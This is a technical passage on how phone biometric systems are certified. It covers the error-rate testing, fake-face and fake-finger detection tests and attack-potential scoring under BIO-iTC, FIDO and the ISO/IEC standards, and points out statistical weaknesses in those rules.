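The general standard for security evaluations of biometric recognition, ISO/IEC's *Information security* (2020), numbered 19989-2, gives the evaluator more to do. It describes testing the error rates as an important part of every such evaluation. The developer must test the rates, and the standard guides the evaluator in reviewing those tests, repeating some of them and running independent ones. The evaluator must also check that any attack detector is switched on during the recognition test, since its false alarms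 can raise the false rejection rate (FRR). A project to revise the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security* (2026), entered the work programme on 27 March 2026.

#### What the performance report contains

Mansfield and Wayman, in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, describe the purpose of such testing as estimating performance in the field. Much of the developer's report is accordingly about test conditions. BIO-iTC requires the developer to cover the following:

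- the exact product and settings, with an explanation of any change made for the test, such as extra code for exporting samples
- the numbers of people, templates, samples and errors, and the method used for the confidence interval
- the intended use and the factors that could affect the result, such as temperature, posture, the time since enrolment and how familiar people were with the device
- how the developer chose the test subjects, for example from its own employees or from the public
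- the instructions that test subjects received, which must match what the phone or its manual tells ordinary users
- the criteria for excluding samples, and how many the developer excluded.

The developer may omit an item if the evaluator accepts the reason. BIO-iTC expects the report to be confidential in most cases and separate from the public security target. A buyer can therefore see the claimed error rates but usually not the number of people tested.

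These rules make it harder to improve the figures by coaching people or quietly dropping bad samples. But they don't require the developer to state whether any of the test subjects' images were in the training data. This is a serious omission because a network may perform better on faces it was trained on than on new ones. The developer also doesn't have to disclose earlier tests that the product failed. That matters because, at a one-sided confidence of 80%, a phone whose true error rate is exactly at the limit has about an even chance of passing at least one of three separate tests.

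#### Age, gender and ethnicity

The developer reports the make-up of the test group by age (in five bands), gender and ethnic background. It can classify ethnic background by the UN's geographical regions or by a measure defined in the country of the test. BIO-iTC recommends that the test group resemble the intended users, but it sets no quotas. It also doesn't require separate error rates for each demographic group or set limits on them.

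A test the size of BIO-iTC's example couldn't support such limits anyway. If 17 of the 174 people belong to one ethnic group, comparing them with one another gives only 17 × 16 = 272 trials. Even with no errors, the 95% upper bound on the false accept rate within that group is about 1.1%, more than 100 times the module's limit. Strangers within a group may also resemble each other more than strangers in general, so the rate within the group could be higher than the overall rate. To show a rate of 0.01% within each group, a developer would need about 174 people from each.

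### FIDO's laboratories test people themselves

In FIDO certification, which is separate from the Common Criteria, an accredited laboratory recruits people and measures the error rates itself. The developer supplies the product and sets its threshold, which stays fixed throughout the test. Version 4.1 of the rules, from January 2025, covers two programmes. One certifies the biometric part of login devices at four BioLevels. The other, added in 2024, certifies systems for remote identity verification (IdV), which compare a selfie with the photograph in an identity document.

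| Level | People for FAR and FRR | Maximum FAR | Maximum FRR | Maximum IAPAR for each type of artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLevel 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| BioLevel 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% |
| BioLevel 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| BioLevel 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% |
| IdV level 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7%, and 4% over all types |
| IdV level 2 | 100 | 0.033% | 7% or 5%, depending on the source of the document photograph | 7%, and 4% over all types |

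The limits for FAR and FRR apply to the upper bound of an 80% confidence interval. In version 3.0, the FIDO Alliance calculated this as a one-sided bound. The IAPAR comes from a separate test with 15 people and has no confidence interval. One passage of version 4.1 assigns the FAR limits to the BioLevels differently from the table, but only the table's assignment is workable, because 25 people are too few to support a FAR of 0.01%.

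A product tested on 245 people can make some false accepts and still pass. In a simulation for version 3.0, the FIDO Alliance found that 23 false accepts in 298,900 comparisons would just meet the 0.01% limit at 80% confidence, as would 17 at 95% confidence. FIDO distributed these errors at random, so a real product whose errors cluster on a few people would probably be allowed fewer. Version 4.1 has ten transactions per person instead of five, which doubles the number of comparisons for the same number of people.

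The 245 "subjects" may also come from fewer than 245 people. FIDO lets a laboratory count up to four fingers of one person as different subjects, but version 3.0 requires at least 123 people. As in BIO-iTC's method, comparisons between two fingers of the same person don't count.

Some of FIDO's limits seem to follow more from the size of the test than from any estimate of risk. For IdV level 2, FIDO Alliance notes that the FAR limit of 1 in 3,000 is based on 100 subjects. These subjects form 4,950 pairs, and the lowest rate that an error-free test of that size can support is 1.61/4,950, or 0.033%. The 7% limit for the FRR is similarly close to 6.4%, the lowest rate that a test of 25 people can support if the system refuses none of them.

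FIDO is somewhat stricter than BIO-iTC about who takes part in testing. In version 3.0, each of three age bands from 18 to 70 must make up 25% to 40% of the subjects, and men and women must each make up 40% to 60%. Nobody under 18 or over 70 takes part, so the certificate provides no direct evidence about older users, whose fingerprints may be worn. Since version 4.0, developers can also choose an evaluation of how much the error rates differ between demographic groups.

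For software that runs on ordinary phones and cameras, the FIDO Alliance gives the laboratory exclusive access to the product during the test and forbids the laboratory from sharing the test images with the developer. The developer therefore can't use them to train the next version.

At BioLevels 1 and 2, the developer still supplies the figure of 1 in 10,000 and must attest to it and support it with test data. In version 3.0, the laboratory runs its own test and rejects the claim if the average FAR it measures is higher. The test uses 25 people with five transactions each, which gives 3,000 comparisons, so a single false accept is enough to reject the claim. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, ten times the claimed rate, and the comparisons were independent, the test would detect the false claim about 95% of the time. Clustered errors would make detection less likely. BIO-iTC's objection to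 gathering large numbers of test subjects hardly applies to a test with 25 people.

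## How resistance to fake faces and fingers is tested

A developer can estimate the false accept rate by recruiting enough strangers, but a tester cannot draw a random sample of fakes. The result depends on which artefacts the tester chooses and how well the tester makes them, since one careful copy may succeed where many clumsy ones fail. BIO-iTC has the evaluator do this testing, although it accepts the developer's own figures for recognition.

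### The ISO/IEC 30107 standards

Testers use the vocabulary and metrics of ISO/IEC 30107, a standard in several parts. Part 1, which the British Standards Institution (not Germany's BSI) lists as *Information technology biometric presentation attack detection framework*, defines the terms. It covers only attacks at the capture device, such as the camera or fingerprint reader, and doesn't prescribe a detection method. Part 2 covers the data a detector records during a presentation, which an investigator may need if other evidence of an attack turns up later. Part 4 adapts the testing rules to mobile devices.

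Part 3 covers testing and reporting. Its second edition, ISO/IEC (2023), came out in January 2023, and Czechia then adopted it as a national standard, ISO/IEC (2024). Part 3 mainly prescribes what to measure and report, including how many artefacts the tester made, how many people's faces or fingers they copied, and how much practice the presenters had. It sets no pass mark and leaves the number of artefacts to the tester.

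The report must also specify how much of the product the tester examined. A test can cover the detector alone if the tester can read the detector's output. In a test of the capture subsystem, the tester sees only whether the device acquired a usable sample, and can't tell whether the detector or the quality check rejected a fake. A full-system test adds the matcher. Each level has its own metrics.

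### Why testers report each species separately

A detector can make two kinds of error, and part 3 has a rate for each:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks with one artefact species that the detector takes for genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the detector takes for attacks.

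A species is a class of artefacts made by the same production method from different people's features. Printed photographs of 20 people, all made with the same printer and paper, are one species. If the detector produces a score, moving its threshold lowers either the APCER or the BPCER and raises the other, as with the FMR and FNMR. Testers can therefore report the BPCER at a fixed APCER. BPCER20, for example, is the BPCER when the APCER is 5%, or 1 in 20.

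The BPCER is a single figure for all genuine users, but the APCER applies to only one species at a time. These invented results for a face detector show why:

| Species | Presentations | Taken for genuine | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Photograph on a screen | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Video on a screen | 250 | 5 | 2% |
| Mask | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| All species together | 1,000 | 62 | 6.2% |

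Anyone with a mask of this kind gets past the detector every time, even though the average error rate is only 6.2%. The average also depends on how many tests the tester runs with each kind of fake. Another 1,000 printed photographs, with ten errors, would lower it to 3.6% without any change to the detector.

To summarise several species in one number, ISO/IEC recommends the highest APCER among the species within reach of an attacker with a given attack potential. In the example this is 100%. One reason is that attackers choose their method. They may also use artefacts that nobody has tested, and ISO/IEC considers the worst observed rate more reliable in that case too. It acknowledges that less knowledgeable attackers, who pick an artefact at random or because it is easy to make, would succeed less often.

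The second reason is weaker than the first. Reporting the worst result among four tested species is more cautious than reporting the average, but an untested fifth species could produce a worse result. ISO/IEC warns that the reported performance provides no information about attacks outside the test.

Part 3 also rules out combining the APCER and BPCER into one figure. With a BPCER of 2%, the detector in the example would have a combined error of 4.1%, which obscures the result for the mask even more. Researchers still publish such figures. *Diff-IrisPAD* (2026), a paper on detecting fake irises, includes the average of the two rates. It notes that the 2017 edition of the standard had already deprecated this average, but that it remains common for comparison with earlier work.

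### One rate for the whole system

A phone normally shows only whether it has unlocked, so an evaluator without access to the detector's output can't measure the APCER. The evaluator can still measure the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), because it covers the whole system.

An attack counts as a success only if the artefact gets past the detector, the quality check and the matcher, so very different products can have the same rate. Consider two invented phones whose quality checks let every fake through:

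| | Fakes that pass the detector | Of those, fakes that match | IAPAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone A | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Phone B | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |

Phone A's detector is nearly useless, and the phone did well because the fakes were poor likenesses. If an attacker made a closer copy that matched 90% of the time, phone A's IAPAR would rise to 81%, while phone B's would stay at 4.5%. The IAPAR correctly measures how often these fakes unlocked each phone, but it is a poor predictor of how often better fakes would.

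A strict matching threshold can also lower the IAPAR. ISO/IEC gives the example of a system with an IAPAR of 0% and a false reject rate (FRR) of 65%. With a more sensible threshold, the same system has an IAPAR of 41% and an FRR of 1%. Part 3 therefore requires testers to report the sum of the two rates, called the relative IAPAR, which is 65% with the strict threshold and 42% with the more sensible one. BIO-iTC doesn't use this sum, but its 5% limit on the FRR or FNMR largely prevents the use of such strict thresholds, provided the phone has the same threshold in both tests.

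Part 3 also bars people from presenting an artefact to a system in which they are enrolled. A sensor may pick up the presenter's own finger beneath a thin fake, and the phone would then unlock because of the real finger.

### BIO-iTC's independent test

BIO-iTC does not require developers to describe how their detector works. According to the Common Criteria instructions for version 1.1 of the module, the evaluator shouldn't ask for a detailed design either, because that goes beyond the module's level of assurance. The evaluator is therefore limited to a black-box test, in which the only evidence is whether fakes unlock the phone.

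Nobody has a complete list of possible artefacts, so two laboratories that each chose their own for black-box testing could reach opposite verdicts on the same phone. To address this, BIO-iTC publishes the PAD toolbox, a set of test items for eye, face, fingerprint and vein recognition. Each item specifies how to make an artefact, with what tools, and how to present it. The evaluator must carry out the items exactly as written and may not skip any. BIO-iTC's toolbox overview of October 2024 narrows the required items to those for the phone's type of sensor. If that type isn't listed, the evaluator makes every artefact.

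BIO-iTC revises each toolbox separately. Its home page has listed version 3 for eye and vein, version 4 for face and version 5 for fingerprint. An evaluation normally uses the version that was current when it began, so the developer knows the requirements in advance and can make the same artefacts and train the detector on them. A pass is therefore evidence of how well the detector handles familiar kinds of artefact, but it doesn't establish how well the detector handles unfamiliar ones.

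#### From enrolment to verdict

The evaluator must start with three different people, not three fingers of one person. Each makes at least five trial enrolments to confirm that the phone can enrol and then recognise them. Anyone whose finger repeatedly fails can try another, and drops out if none works.

The evaluator next makes three artefacts from each person, nine in all, and labels each one. The test report must include enough detail for someone to make them again. Where the certification scheme has no rules on this, BIO-iTC recommends photographs or video of the main steps.

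Old artefacts can make a phone look more secure than it is. Some fingerprint copies deteriorate within weeks, and a copy made in winter may not match a finger enrolled in summer, when the skin is less dry. BIO-iTC lets laboratories reuse artefacts, with extra storage and reporting rules for those more than five weeks old. But no test may rely on stored artefacts alone. The evaluator compares them with fresh ones and replaces any that perform much worse.

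The evaluator then presents each artefact to the phone ten times and counts how often the phone accepts it as the enrolled person:

| Result for one artefact | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 match in 10 presentations | The phone passes on this artefact |
| 2 matches in 10 | The evaluator makes 10 more presentations |
| 2 matches in 20 | The phone passes on this artefact |
| 3 matches at any point | The phone fails the test |

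In the last row, three matches in 20 give an IAPAR of exactly 15%. The requirement permits that rate, so the test is slightly stricter than the requirement. BIO-iTC mistakenly explains the row by saying that the IAPAR has exceeded 15%.

The rule also applies to each artefact separately, not to the species as a whole. A phone fails if it accepts one artefact three times in ten and always rejects the other eight, even though its IAPAR for the species is only 3.3%. A phone that accepts each of the nine once in ten passes with an IAPAR of 10%. This makes sense if the aim is to find a single fake that works repeatedly, because an attacker who has one doesn't need the other eight. During penetration testing, the evaluator tries to improve artefacts that succeeded once or twice without causing the phone to fail.

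If the developer claims attack detection at enrolment, the evaluator can apply the same method there. This gives a practical meaning to a requirement that, read literally, forbids enrolling even one fake. The ten presentations and the tolerance for one or two successes presumably also apply at enrolment.

### The chance of passing

The counts can be turned into a probability. Let *p* be the share of presentations in which an artefact unlocks the phone, and assume that the presentations are independent. The phone passes on that artefact if it accepts none or one of the first ten, or two of the first ten and none of the next ten:

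P(pass) = (1 − *p*)¹⁰ + 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹ + 45*p*²(1 − *p*)¹⁸

If *p* is the same for all nine artefacts, the chance of passing the whole test is this probability raised to the ninth power.

| True acceptance rate *p* | Chance of passing on one artefact | Chance of passing on all nine |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.6% | 97% |
| 5% | 96% | 68% |
| 7% | 91% | 42% |
| 10% | 80% | 14% |
| 15% | 60% | 1% |

On these assumptions, the test is much harder to pass than the 15% limit suggests. A phone with a true rate of 10% meets the requirement but fails the test about six times in seven, and even at 5% it fails nearly one time in three. A pass is therefore fairly strong evidence that a phone meets the limit, since one with a true rate above about 12% would have less than a 5% chance of passing.

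BIO-iTC mentions nine artefacts in total, but a toolbox with several test items probably needs nine for each item, which further lowers the chance of passing. With five items and a true rate of 5% throughout, a phone would pass all 45 artefacts only about 15% of the time.

Ten presentations give little evidence about any one artefact. If none of them match, the 95% upper bound on the artefact's true acceptance rate is about 26%. If one matches, which is also a pass, the bound is 39%. The evaluator would need 19 presentations without a match to bring the bound down to 15%.

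ISO/IEC defends small tests by arguing that it doesn't take many presentations to establish whether an attack succeeds reproducibly. For genuine users, it wants enough presentations to satisfy the rule of 30, a rule of thumb that calls for at least 30 observed errors. At a BPCER of 5%, that means about 600 presentations. The argument for small tests holds for fakes that work well, because an artefact that unlocks the phone half the time has only a 1% chance of going undetected in BIO-iTC's test. But ten presentations can't reliably confirm a low error rate.

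#### When the artefacts differ

The strong result for nine artefacts assumes that they all have the same acceptance rate, which may not be true of handmade objects. In an extreme case, 15% of artefacts always unlock the phone and the rest never do. The average rate is still 15%, but the phone now passes if none of the evaluator's nine artefacts can unlock it, which has a probability of 0.85⁹, or 23%, instead of 1%.

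The problem is worse if an attack's success depends on whose face or finger is copied. Suppose the phone always accepts copies of 15% of people and never accepts copies of anyone else. There is a 61% chance that none of the three test subjects belongs to that 15%, and making more artefacts from the same three people wouldn't reduce that chance. With 15 people, the number in the FIDO Alliance's test, the chance of missing them all falls to 9%. However, FIDO sets its limit for each type of artefact, so a phone that accepted copies of two of the 15 people would still be within the limit, at 13%, whereas accepting copies of one person would be enough to fail BIO-iTC's test.

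#### Attempts or transactions

The developer's recognition claim determines whether the evaluator counts attempts or transactions, and this can matter more than the true acceptance rate. Suppose a transaction allows five independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of fooling the phone. The phone passes on all nine artefacts 68% of the time if the evaluator counts attempts, but almost never if the evaluator counts transactions. The real gap is probably smaller, but a developer who expects to claim attack detection has a good reason to claim the FMR and FNMR, which are counted per attempt.

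### The counts and the 7% limit

These counts are older than the 7% limit. A BIO-iTC draft of May 2019 already specified ten presentations for each artefact and ten more after two matches. The overview of October 2024 introduced the higher detection levels but kept the same table and its reference to 15%.

The table can't be used unchanged for a phone that claims PAD-L2 or PAD-L3, because BIO-iTC's draft of version 2.1 limits the IAPAR to 7% at those levels. The table passes one match in ten or two in 20, and both are 10%. BIO-iTC states that no test item may allow an IAPAR above the limit. Where a toolbox conflicts with the overview, the toolbox takes precedence, so BIO-iTC can set different counts in the toolboxes for PAD-L2. It has been working on these toolboxes. The ICCC abstract from September 2026 lists updates to their publication, and plans for PAD-L3 for face.

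Forbidding any match in ten presentations would be harsh, because a phone that accepts artefacts 1% of the time, far below the 7% limit, would pass on all nine artefacts only about 40% of the time. BIO-iTC could instead have the evaluator present each artefact at least 15 times, the smallest number at which one match stays within the limit. Or it could pool the nine artefacts and allow six matches in 90 presentations. Pooling would follow the definition of the IAPAR more closely, but a phone could then pass even if it accepted one artefact six times in ten.

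### The general standard for evaluators

Other biometric products have no BIO-iTC toolbox, but evaluators can use ISO/IEC 19989-3 (2020), which applies the Common Criteria to attack detection in general. It builds on the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 30107-3 and so uses that edition's name for the IAPAR, the impostor attack presentation match rate. The metrics depend on the target of evaluation. A product that contains only a detector, like those covered by the German profiles of 2009, has no matcher and therefore no IAPAR, so the evaluator needs the APCER and BPCER instead.

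The standard has a clause on minimum test sizes and maximum error rates, which ISO/IEC 30107-3 largely leaves to the tester. It also divides the work between developer and evaluator differently from BIO-iTC. The developer must functionally test the detector, and the evaluator's own independent test is statistical only in some evaluations. When a phone is evaluated against the BIO-iTC module and the developer claims attack detection, the evaluator always presents each artefact ten times.

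ISO/IEC 19989-3 calls an artefact species "standard" if a certification body or technical community has specified it for evaluations, as is the case for the species in the BIO-iTC toolbox. Where no standard species exist, the developer prepares artefacts and supplies them to the evaluator. This gives the developer considerable influence over which fakes its product will face, and it has a strong incentive to choose ones that the detector already catches. As a safeguard, the evaluator should use current information about attacks to judge whether the artefacts represent what real attackers would use. This safeguard depends on the evaluator's knowledge and judgement, which vary between laboratories, and a shared toolbox reduces that variation.

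According to the standard, functional testing can show that a detector has weaknesses but "cannot prove that no vulnerabilities exist". The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC (2020) has marked the standard for revision since 20 March 2026, so its test sizes and metrics may change.

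## How attacks are searched for and rated by effort

A phone that passes the fixed test moves on to penetration testing, in which the evaluator tries to find a fake that beats it. The evaluator no longer has to follow the PAD toolbox exactly. An attacker with enough money, skill and time could probably beat any detector, so a successful attack doesn't automatically fail the phone. The evaluator has to rate how much effort the attack takes, and only attacks below a certain rating count against the phone.

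### A week to beat the phone

In a 2019 draft, BIO-iTC called the toolbox "not suitable for any test in the context of AVA_VAN", the family of requirements for vulnerability analysis. It later changed its position. According to the Common Criteria instructions for version 1.1 of the module, evaluators at AVA_VAN.1, the lowest level, devise their tests from public information, much of which the toolbox already collects.

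The evaluator starts with the artefacts the phone accepted most often in the fixed test, such as one with two matches in 20 presentations. If the phone rejected them all, the evaluator picks those that most closely resemble the real face or finger.

The evaluator may then make better versions by varying the materials or equipment, copying different people, or practising how to present the artefact. Each new version must take about as much time and money as the original, so that the attack stays within the lowest effort class. Practice matters because the evaluator has no design documents and can find the best distance from the sensor only by trial and error. BIO-iTC also refers evaluators to research papers, whose instructions take precedence over the toolbox's more general ones. It considers the papers valuable if the phone's detector resembles the one the researchers tested, but an evaluator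 who has never seen the detector's design can only guess whether it does.

The evaluator has one week for all this, or the equivalent of a week for each type of sensor. The phone fails if the evaluator finds an artefact with an IAPAR above the claimed limit and an attacker with Basic attack potential, the lowest class, could reproduce the result reliably, not just once by luck.

Within that week the evaluator can present one artefact as often as time allows, which partly makes up for the weakness of the fixed test. Suppose an artefact unlocks the phone 20% of the time, when the limit is 15%. The fixed test has about a 41% chance of missing this. With 200 further presentations, the evaluator would measure a rate above 15% about 95% of the time. The extra presentations help only if the evaluator picks that artefact for further testing.

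### From the "golden fake" to a points score

The method for rating effort owes much to Biometrics Evaluation and Testing (BEAT), an EU-funded research project that ran for four years from March 2012. One of the project's aims, according to the EU's research database CORDIS, was to produce documents for Common Criteria evaluations. Idiap, the Swiss institute that coordinated BEAT, says on its page *Biometrics Evaluation and Testing (BEAT)* that the advisory board included people from Germany's BSI and its Spanish and French counterparts. The Spanish authority had already issued guidance on rating attacks on fingerprint verification, CCN (2010), which it revised after comments from the German and French authorities.

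Tekampe, Merle and colleagues (2014) set out BEAT's approach in *Description of metrics for the evaluation of vulnerabilities to direct attacks*. They pointed out that a system that recognises 99% of all fakes may still be insecure, because one "golden fake" may beat it repeatedly. They therefore proposed measuring error rates and effort separately.

Their error measure combines two rates:

FAR_ω = ω · SFAR + (1 − ω) · FAR

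SFAR is the share of fakes that the system accepts, and ω, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to fakes. ω should be low at a supervised airport gate, where fakes are hard to use, and higher on an unattended phone. The combined rate depends heavily on ω. A system that accepts 15% of fakes and 0.01% of strangers has a combined rate of 1.5% if ω is 0.1 and 7.5% if ω is 0.5. Nobody knows in advance how often attackers will use fakes, but an evaluator can rate the effort an attack takes without this information.

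For effort, Tekampe and colleagues started from the ordinary Common Criteria method, which adds up points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment. They saw a drawback in giving an attack one overall rating, since an attack may take extensive research to find but be quick and easy to repeat once somebody has published it. Evaluators of smart cards had dealt with this by rating two phases separately:

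- **Identification** is finding the attack. Somebody works out how to beat the product, shows that it works and writes a step-by-step script.
- **Exploitation** is carrying it out. Somebody, possibly a different person, follows the script against a particular target.

Tekampe and colleagues adopted this division but assigned no points. The project left those to a later report, *Toward Common Criteria evaluations of biometric systems*, due in February 2016. ISO/IEC 19989-3, the 2020 standard on evaluating attack detection, has a clause on rating vulnerabilities and an annex of worked calculations, according to its contents list. BIO-iTC's 2022 instructions cite both BEAT and the first part of ISO/IEC 19989, and some of their definitions repeat BEAT's wording almost exactly. ISO/IEC's working draft *Biometric data injection attack detection* has its own method for rating attacks that avoid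 the sensor rather than show it a fake.

BEAT's 2014 outline had no separate rating for the time needed to carry out an attack, and it counted the work of obtaining the victim's fingerprint or face image towards preparation time. BIO-iTC's table gives each its own score.

### How the points add up

The evaluator adds the points for both phases, using this table from the Common Criteria instructions:

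| Factor | Points for finding the attack | Points for carrying it out |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, longer 8 | Up to a day 0, a week 2, two weeks 4, a month 8, longer 16 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 2, expert 4, multiple experts 8 | Layman 0, proficient 4, expert 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 2, sensitive 4, critical 8 | Not scored |
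| Access to the device | Easy 0, moderate 2, difficult 4 | Easy 0, moderate 4, difficult 8 |
| Access to the victim's biometric trait | Not scored | Without the victim noticing 0, without full cooperation 2, with full cooperation 4 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 2, bespoke 4 | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 8 |

A layman can follow published instructions, a proficient attacker can adapt a known attack to a new product, and an expert can invent a new attack. Knowledge of the product counts only towards finding the attack, because the resulting script contains whatever an attacker needs to know to carry it out. Where both phases have a score, carrying out the attack earns twice as many points as finding it. One possible justification is that attackers need to find an attack only once but have to carry it out again for each victim.

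For phones, BIO-iTC sets some of the values. Access to the phone is rated easy for finding the attack, since anyone can buy one, and moderate for carrying it out, because the phone disables biometric unlocking after too many failures. The time for finding the attack should be at most a week, which is the length of the penetration test.

The total determines the attack potential, and therefore the highest AVA_VAN level that the product can still meet if the attack works:

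| Total points | Attack potential | Highest level the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Basic | None |
| 10 to 19 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 20 to 29 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 30 to 39 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 40 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

The same fake can have several ratings, depending on who makes it. Suppose carrying out the attack scores 6 points. Finding a version that works adds 4 points for a layman who needs a month and 2 for a proficient attacker who needs a day, so the totals are 10 and 8. Tekampe and colleagues argue that evaluators should rate every plausible combination and use the lowest total, since attackers take the easiest route. Here that is 8, so the attack is rated Basic.

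### A verdict that turns on two points

In a hypothetical example, a phone's maker claims the lowest level of attack detection. A proficient evaluator finds an attack within a week, using public information and standard equipment. A layman could then carry it out in a day, using an image of the victim that can be captured in a moment without their full cooperation.

| | Image without full cooperation | Image with full cooperation |
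|---|---|---|
| Finding: up to a week | 1 | 1 |
| Finding: proficient | 2 | 2 |
| Carrying out: moderate access to the phone | 4 | 4 |
| Carrying out: access to the victim's trait | 2 | 4 |
| All other factors | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **9** | **11** |
| **Attack potential** | Basic | Enhanced-Basic |

If an attack's total is 9, the phone must resist it, and it fails if the artefact's IAPAR is reliably above the limit. A total of 11 puts the attack outside the lowest level, so the phone can pass even if the artefact unlocks it every time.

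The two points depend on how hard it is to copy the victim's trait, not on the detector, so of two phones with equally poor detectors, one can pass and the other fail. Common Criteria acknowledges this tension, since its evaluations concern a system's intrinsic resistance and the evaluator of a detector starts with a good image. BIO-iTC still scores access to the trait because obtaining the image is part of any real attack and the score allows comparisons between different biometrics. This is fair to the phone's owner, who benefits if a trait is hard to copy.

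The benefit lasts only while the trait is hard to copy. BIO-iTC gives a detailed 3D scan of the face as an example of a copy that needs full cooperation. If attackers learned to build an equally good model from photographs on the internet, the score for access would fall from 4 to 0 and the total from 11 to 7. A phone that had passed should then fail, even though the phone itself had not changed.

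Publishing an attack similarly lowers its rating. If an expert takes a month to find an attack, the total in this example is 4 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 14. Once clear instructions are public and a layman can follow them within a day, the total drops to 6. The rating therefore reflects what attackers know on the day of the evaluation, and it will usually fall as methods spread and equipment gets cheaper.

The lowest level also requires a phone to resist only attacks that a layman can carry out with standard equipment. Moderate access uses up 4 of the 9 points available. An attack that takes specialised equipment to carry out scores another 4, plus 2 for needing the equipment in the search, which brings the total to 10 and puts the attack over the limit. The total is the same for an attack that takes more than a layman's skill to carry out, assuming that finding it takes at least as much skill.

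The evaluator still lacks the time to find some attacks of this kind. If a layman needs a month to find an attack but can then copy a trait without the victim noticing, the total is 8 and the phone ought to resist the attack, yet the evaluator has only a week to find it. BIO-iTC reduces the problem by checking that each new toolbox covers every known artefact species within the Basic class, but this does not help with unpublished fakes.

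Any scale with a pass mark produces near misses, but this one at least makes the reasons for a verdict visible. Each test item in the toolbox comes with suggestions for rating it, and BIO-iTC requires evaluators who change the rating to report and justify the change. But BIO-iTC also describes the points table as a guide that evaluators may modify with proper justification. When one or two points decide the verdict, a lot depends on the evaluator's judgement and on the certification body that reviews it.

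### Three levels of attack detection

The detection levels PAD-L1, PAD-L2 and PAD-L3 correspond to the three lowest ranges of points. Each level includes the tests of the levels below it. The labels differ between documents:

| Detection level | Range of attacks it adds | Label in the 2022 rating table | Label in the toolbox overview, version 1.2 | AVA_VAN level in the 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
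| PAD-L1 | Below 10 | Basic | Enhanced Basic | AVA_VAN.1 |
| PAD-L2 | 10 to 19 | Enhanced-Basic | Moderate | AVA_VAN.2 |
| PAD-L3 | 20 to 29 | Moderate | High | AVA_VAN.3 |

BIO-iTC puts its labels under the heading "Attack Potential Required to Exploit" in version 1.2 of the toolbox overview, from October 2024. These labels probably describe the attacker who could still beat a phone at each level, while the 2022 labels describe the attacks themselves. The draft of version 2.1 returns to "Enhanced-Basic" for PAD-L2 and uses "Medium", presumably meaning "Moderate", for PAD-L3. The points are a better basis than the labels for comparing two products.

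The AVA_VAN levels in the last column don't fit the 2022 thresholds either. By those thresholds, a product that resists every attack below 20 points meets AVA_VAN.3, and one that resists every attack below 30 meets AVA_VAN.4. The draft assigns AVA_VAN.2 and AVA_VAN.3 instead, so a phone at PAD-L2 or PAD-L3 has to resist stronger fakes than its AVA_VAN level normally requires.

The thresholds or the scores may change, because the draft adds values to the points table. BIO-iTC explains in its overview of the draft that these values follow current ISO proposals and that it will adopt ISO's final values if they differ. Even a small change could move an attack into another class, so a certificate issued under the 2022 table may not be directly comparable with a later one.

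#### A stricter level for one part of the phone

The phone as a whole may have to meet only AVA_VAN.1 even if its maker wants a higher level for the face or fingerprint system. In 2024, BIO-iTC left this for the evaluator and the national certification scheme to resolve. The 2026 draft uses multi-assurance evaluation, an option in the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria. One set of assurance requirements applies to the entire product, and a stricter set applies to a specified part, in this case the biometric system.

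The maker can thus claim AVA_VAN.3 for face recognition without having the operating system evaluated to the same depth. BIO-iTC had earlier mentioned this approach as a possible route to certificates that other countries would recognise. Because the approach was new, BIO-iTC asked reviewers to check this part more closely when it released the draft.

#### Higher levels without the design documents

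AVA_VAN.2 normally requires the developer to supply a security architecture description, a functional specification and a basic design. AVA_VAN.3 requires a more detailed specification and design, as well as the implementation representation, usually source code, and evidence of testing against the design. BIO-iTC removes all these additional requirements for attack detection because the higher levels are meant to cover better fakes, not attacks that bypass the detector or inject data behind the sensor. It expects attackers to know little or nothing about the design, and the toolbox's fakes work or fail regardless of the design.

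This is more reasonable for a learned detector than for ordinary software, because even an evaluator who had the source code would have to present fakes to the phone.

However, design information could help the evaluator choose fakes, for example by revealing which physical signals the detector relies on. It could also help attackers, and the points table counts it in an attack's rating. If the attack rated 9 points also required restricted information, which a developer shares only with selected partners, its total would be 11. That is well within the range for PAD-L2, but an evaluator without the information could find the attack only by luck. A PAD-L2 or PAD-L3 claim is therefore good evidence about attackers who know little of the design, but weak evidence about better-informed attackers whose attacks have the same number of points.

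The AVA_VAN number could mislead a buyer who knows it from other products. AVA_VAN.3 normally means that the evaluator had access to source code when looking for weaknesses, but for a phone's attack detection under this draft, it means that the evaluator tested the phone with more demanding fakes.

### Fakes that are not yet in the toolbox

Before penetration testing, the evaluator has to search for artefact species that became public after the toolbox's release. The search covers only artificial ones, not attacks with real body parts. The normal test plan already includes slight variations on listed artefacts. If an artefact or its materials differ significantly from those listed, the Common Criteria instructions require the evaluator to report it to BIO-iTC. The evaluator may use it only after BIO-iTC has approved it and published it in a new version of the toolbox, which typically takes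 no more than two weeks.

The rule makes evaluations more comparable. Without it, a phone's result could depend on whether its laboratory had read a particular paper, and developers would have a reason to avoid the laboratories with the best researchers. Central approval also means that one group decides whether a new fake belongs in the Basic class. The rule improves security too, because a fake that one laboratory reports becomes part of every laboratory's later tests.

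The evaluator may know of a published fake that reliably unlocks the phone under evaluation and still be unable to count the result. Even a two-week wait for the new version is longer than the penetration test, although an evaluator who searches for attacks early enough could wait for it.

BIO-iTC's rules on which toolbox version to use can make the delay much longer. Under the 2022 instructions, the evaluator must use the latest version at the time of the evaluation. The 2024 overview generally fixes the version at the start instead, though a national scheme may decide otherwise. Fakes added to the toolbox after that don't count, however long the evaluation lasts, so the phone could be certified after BIO-iTC had listed instructions for beating it.

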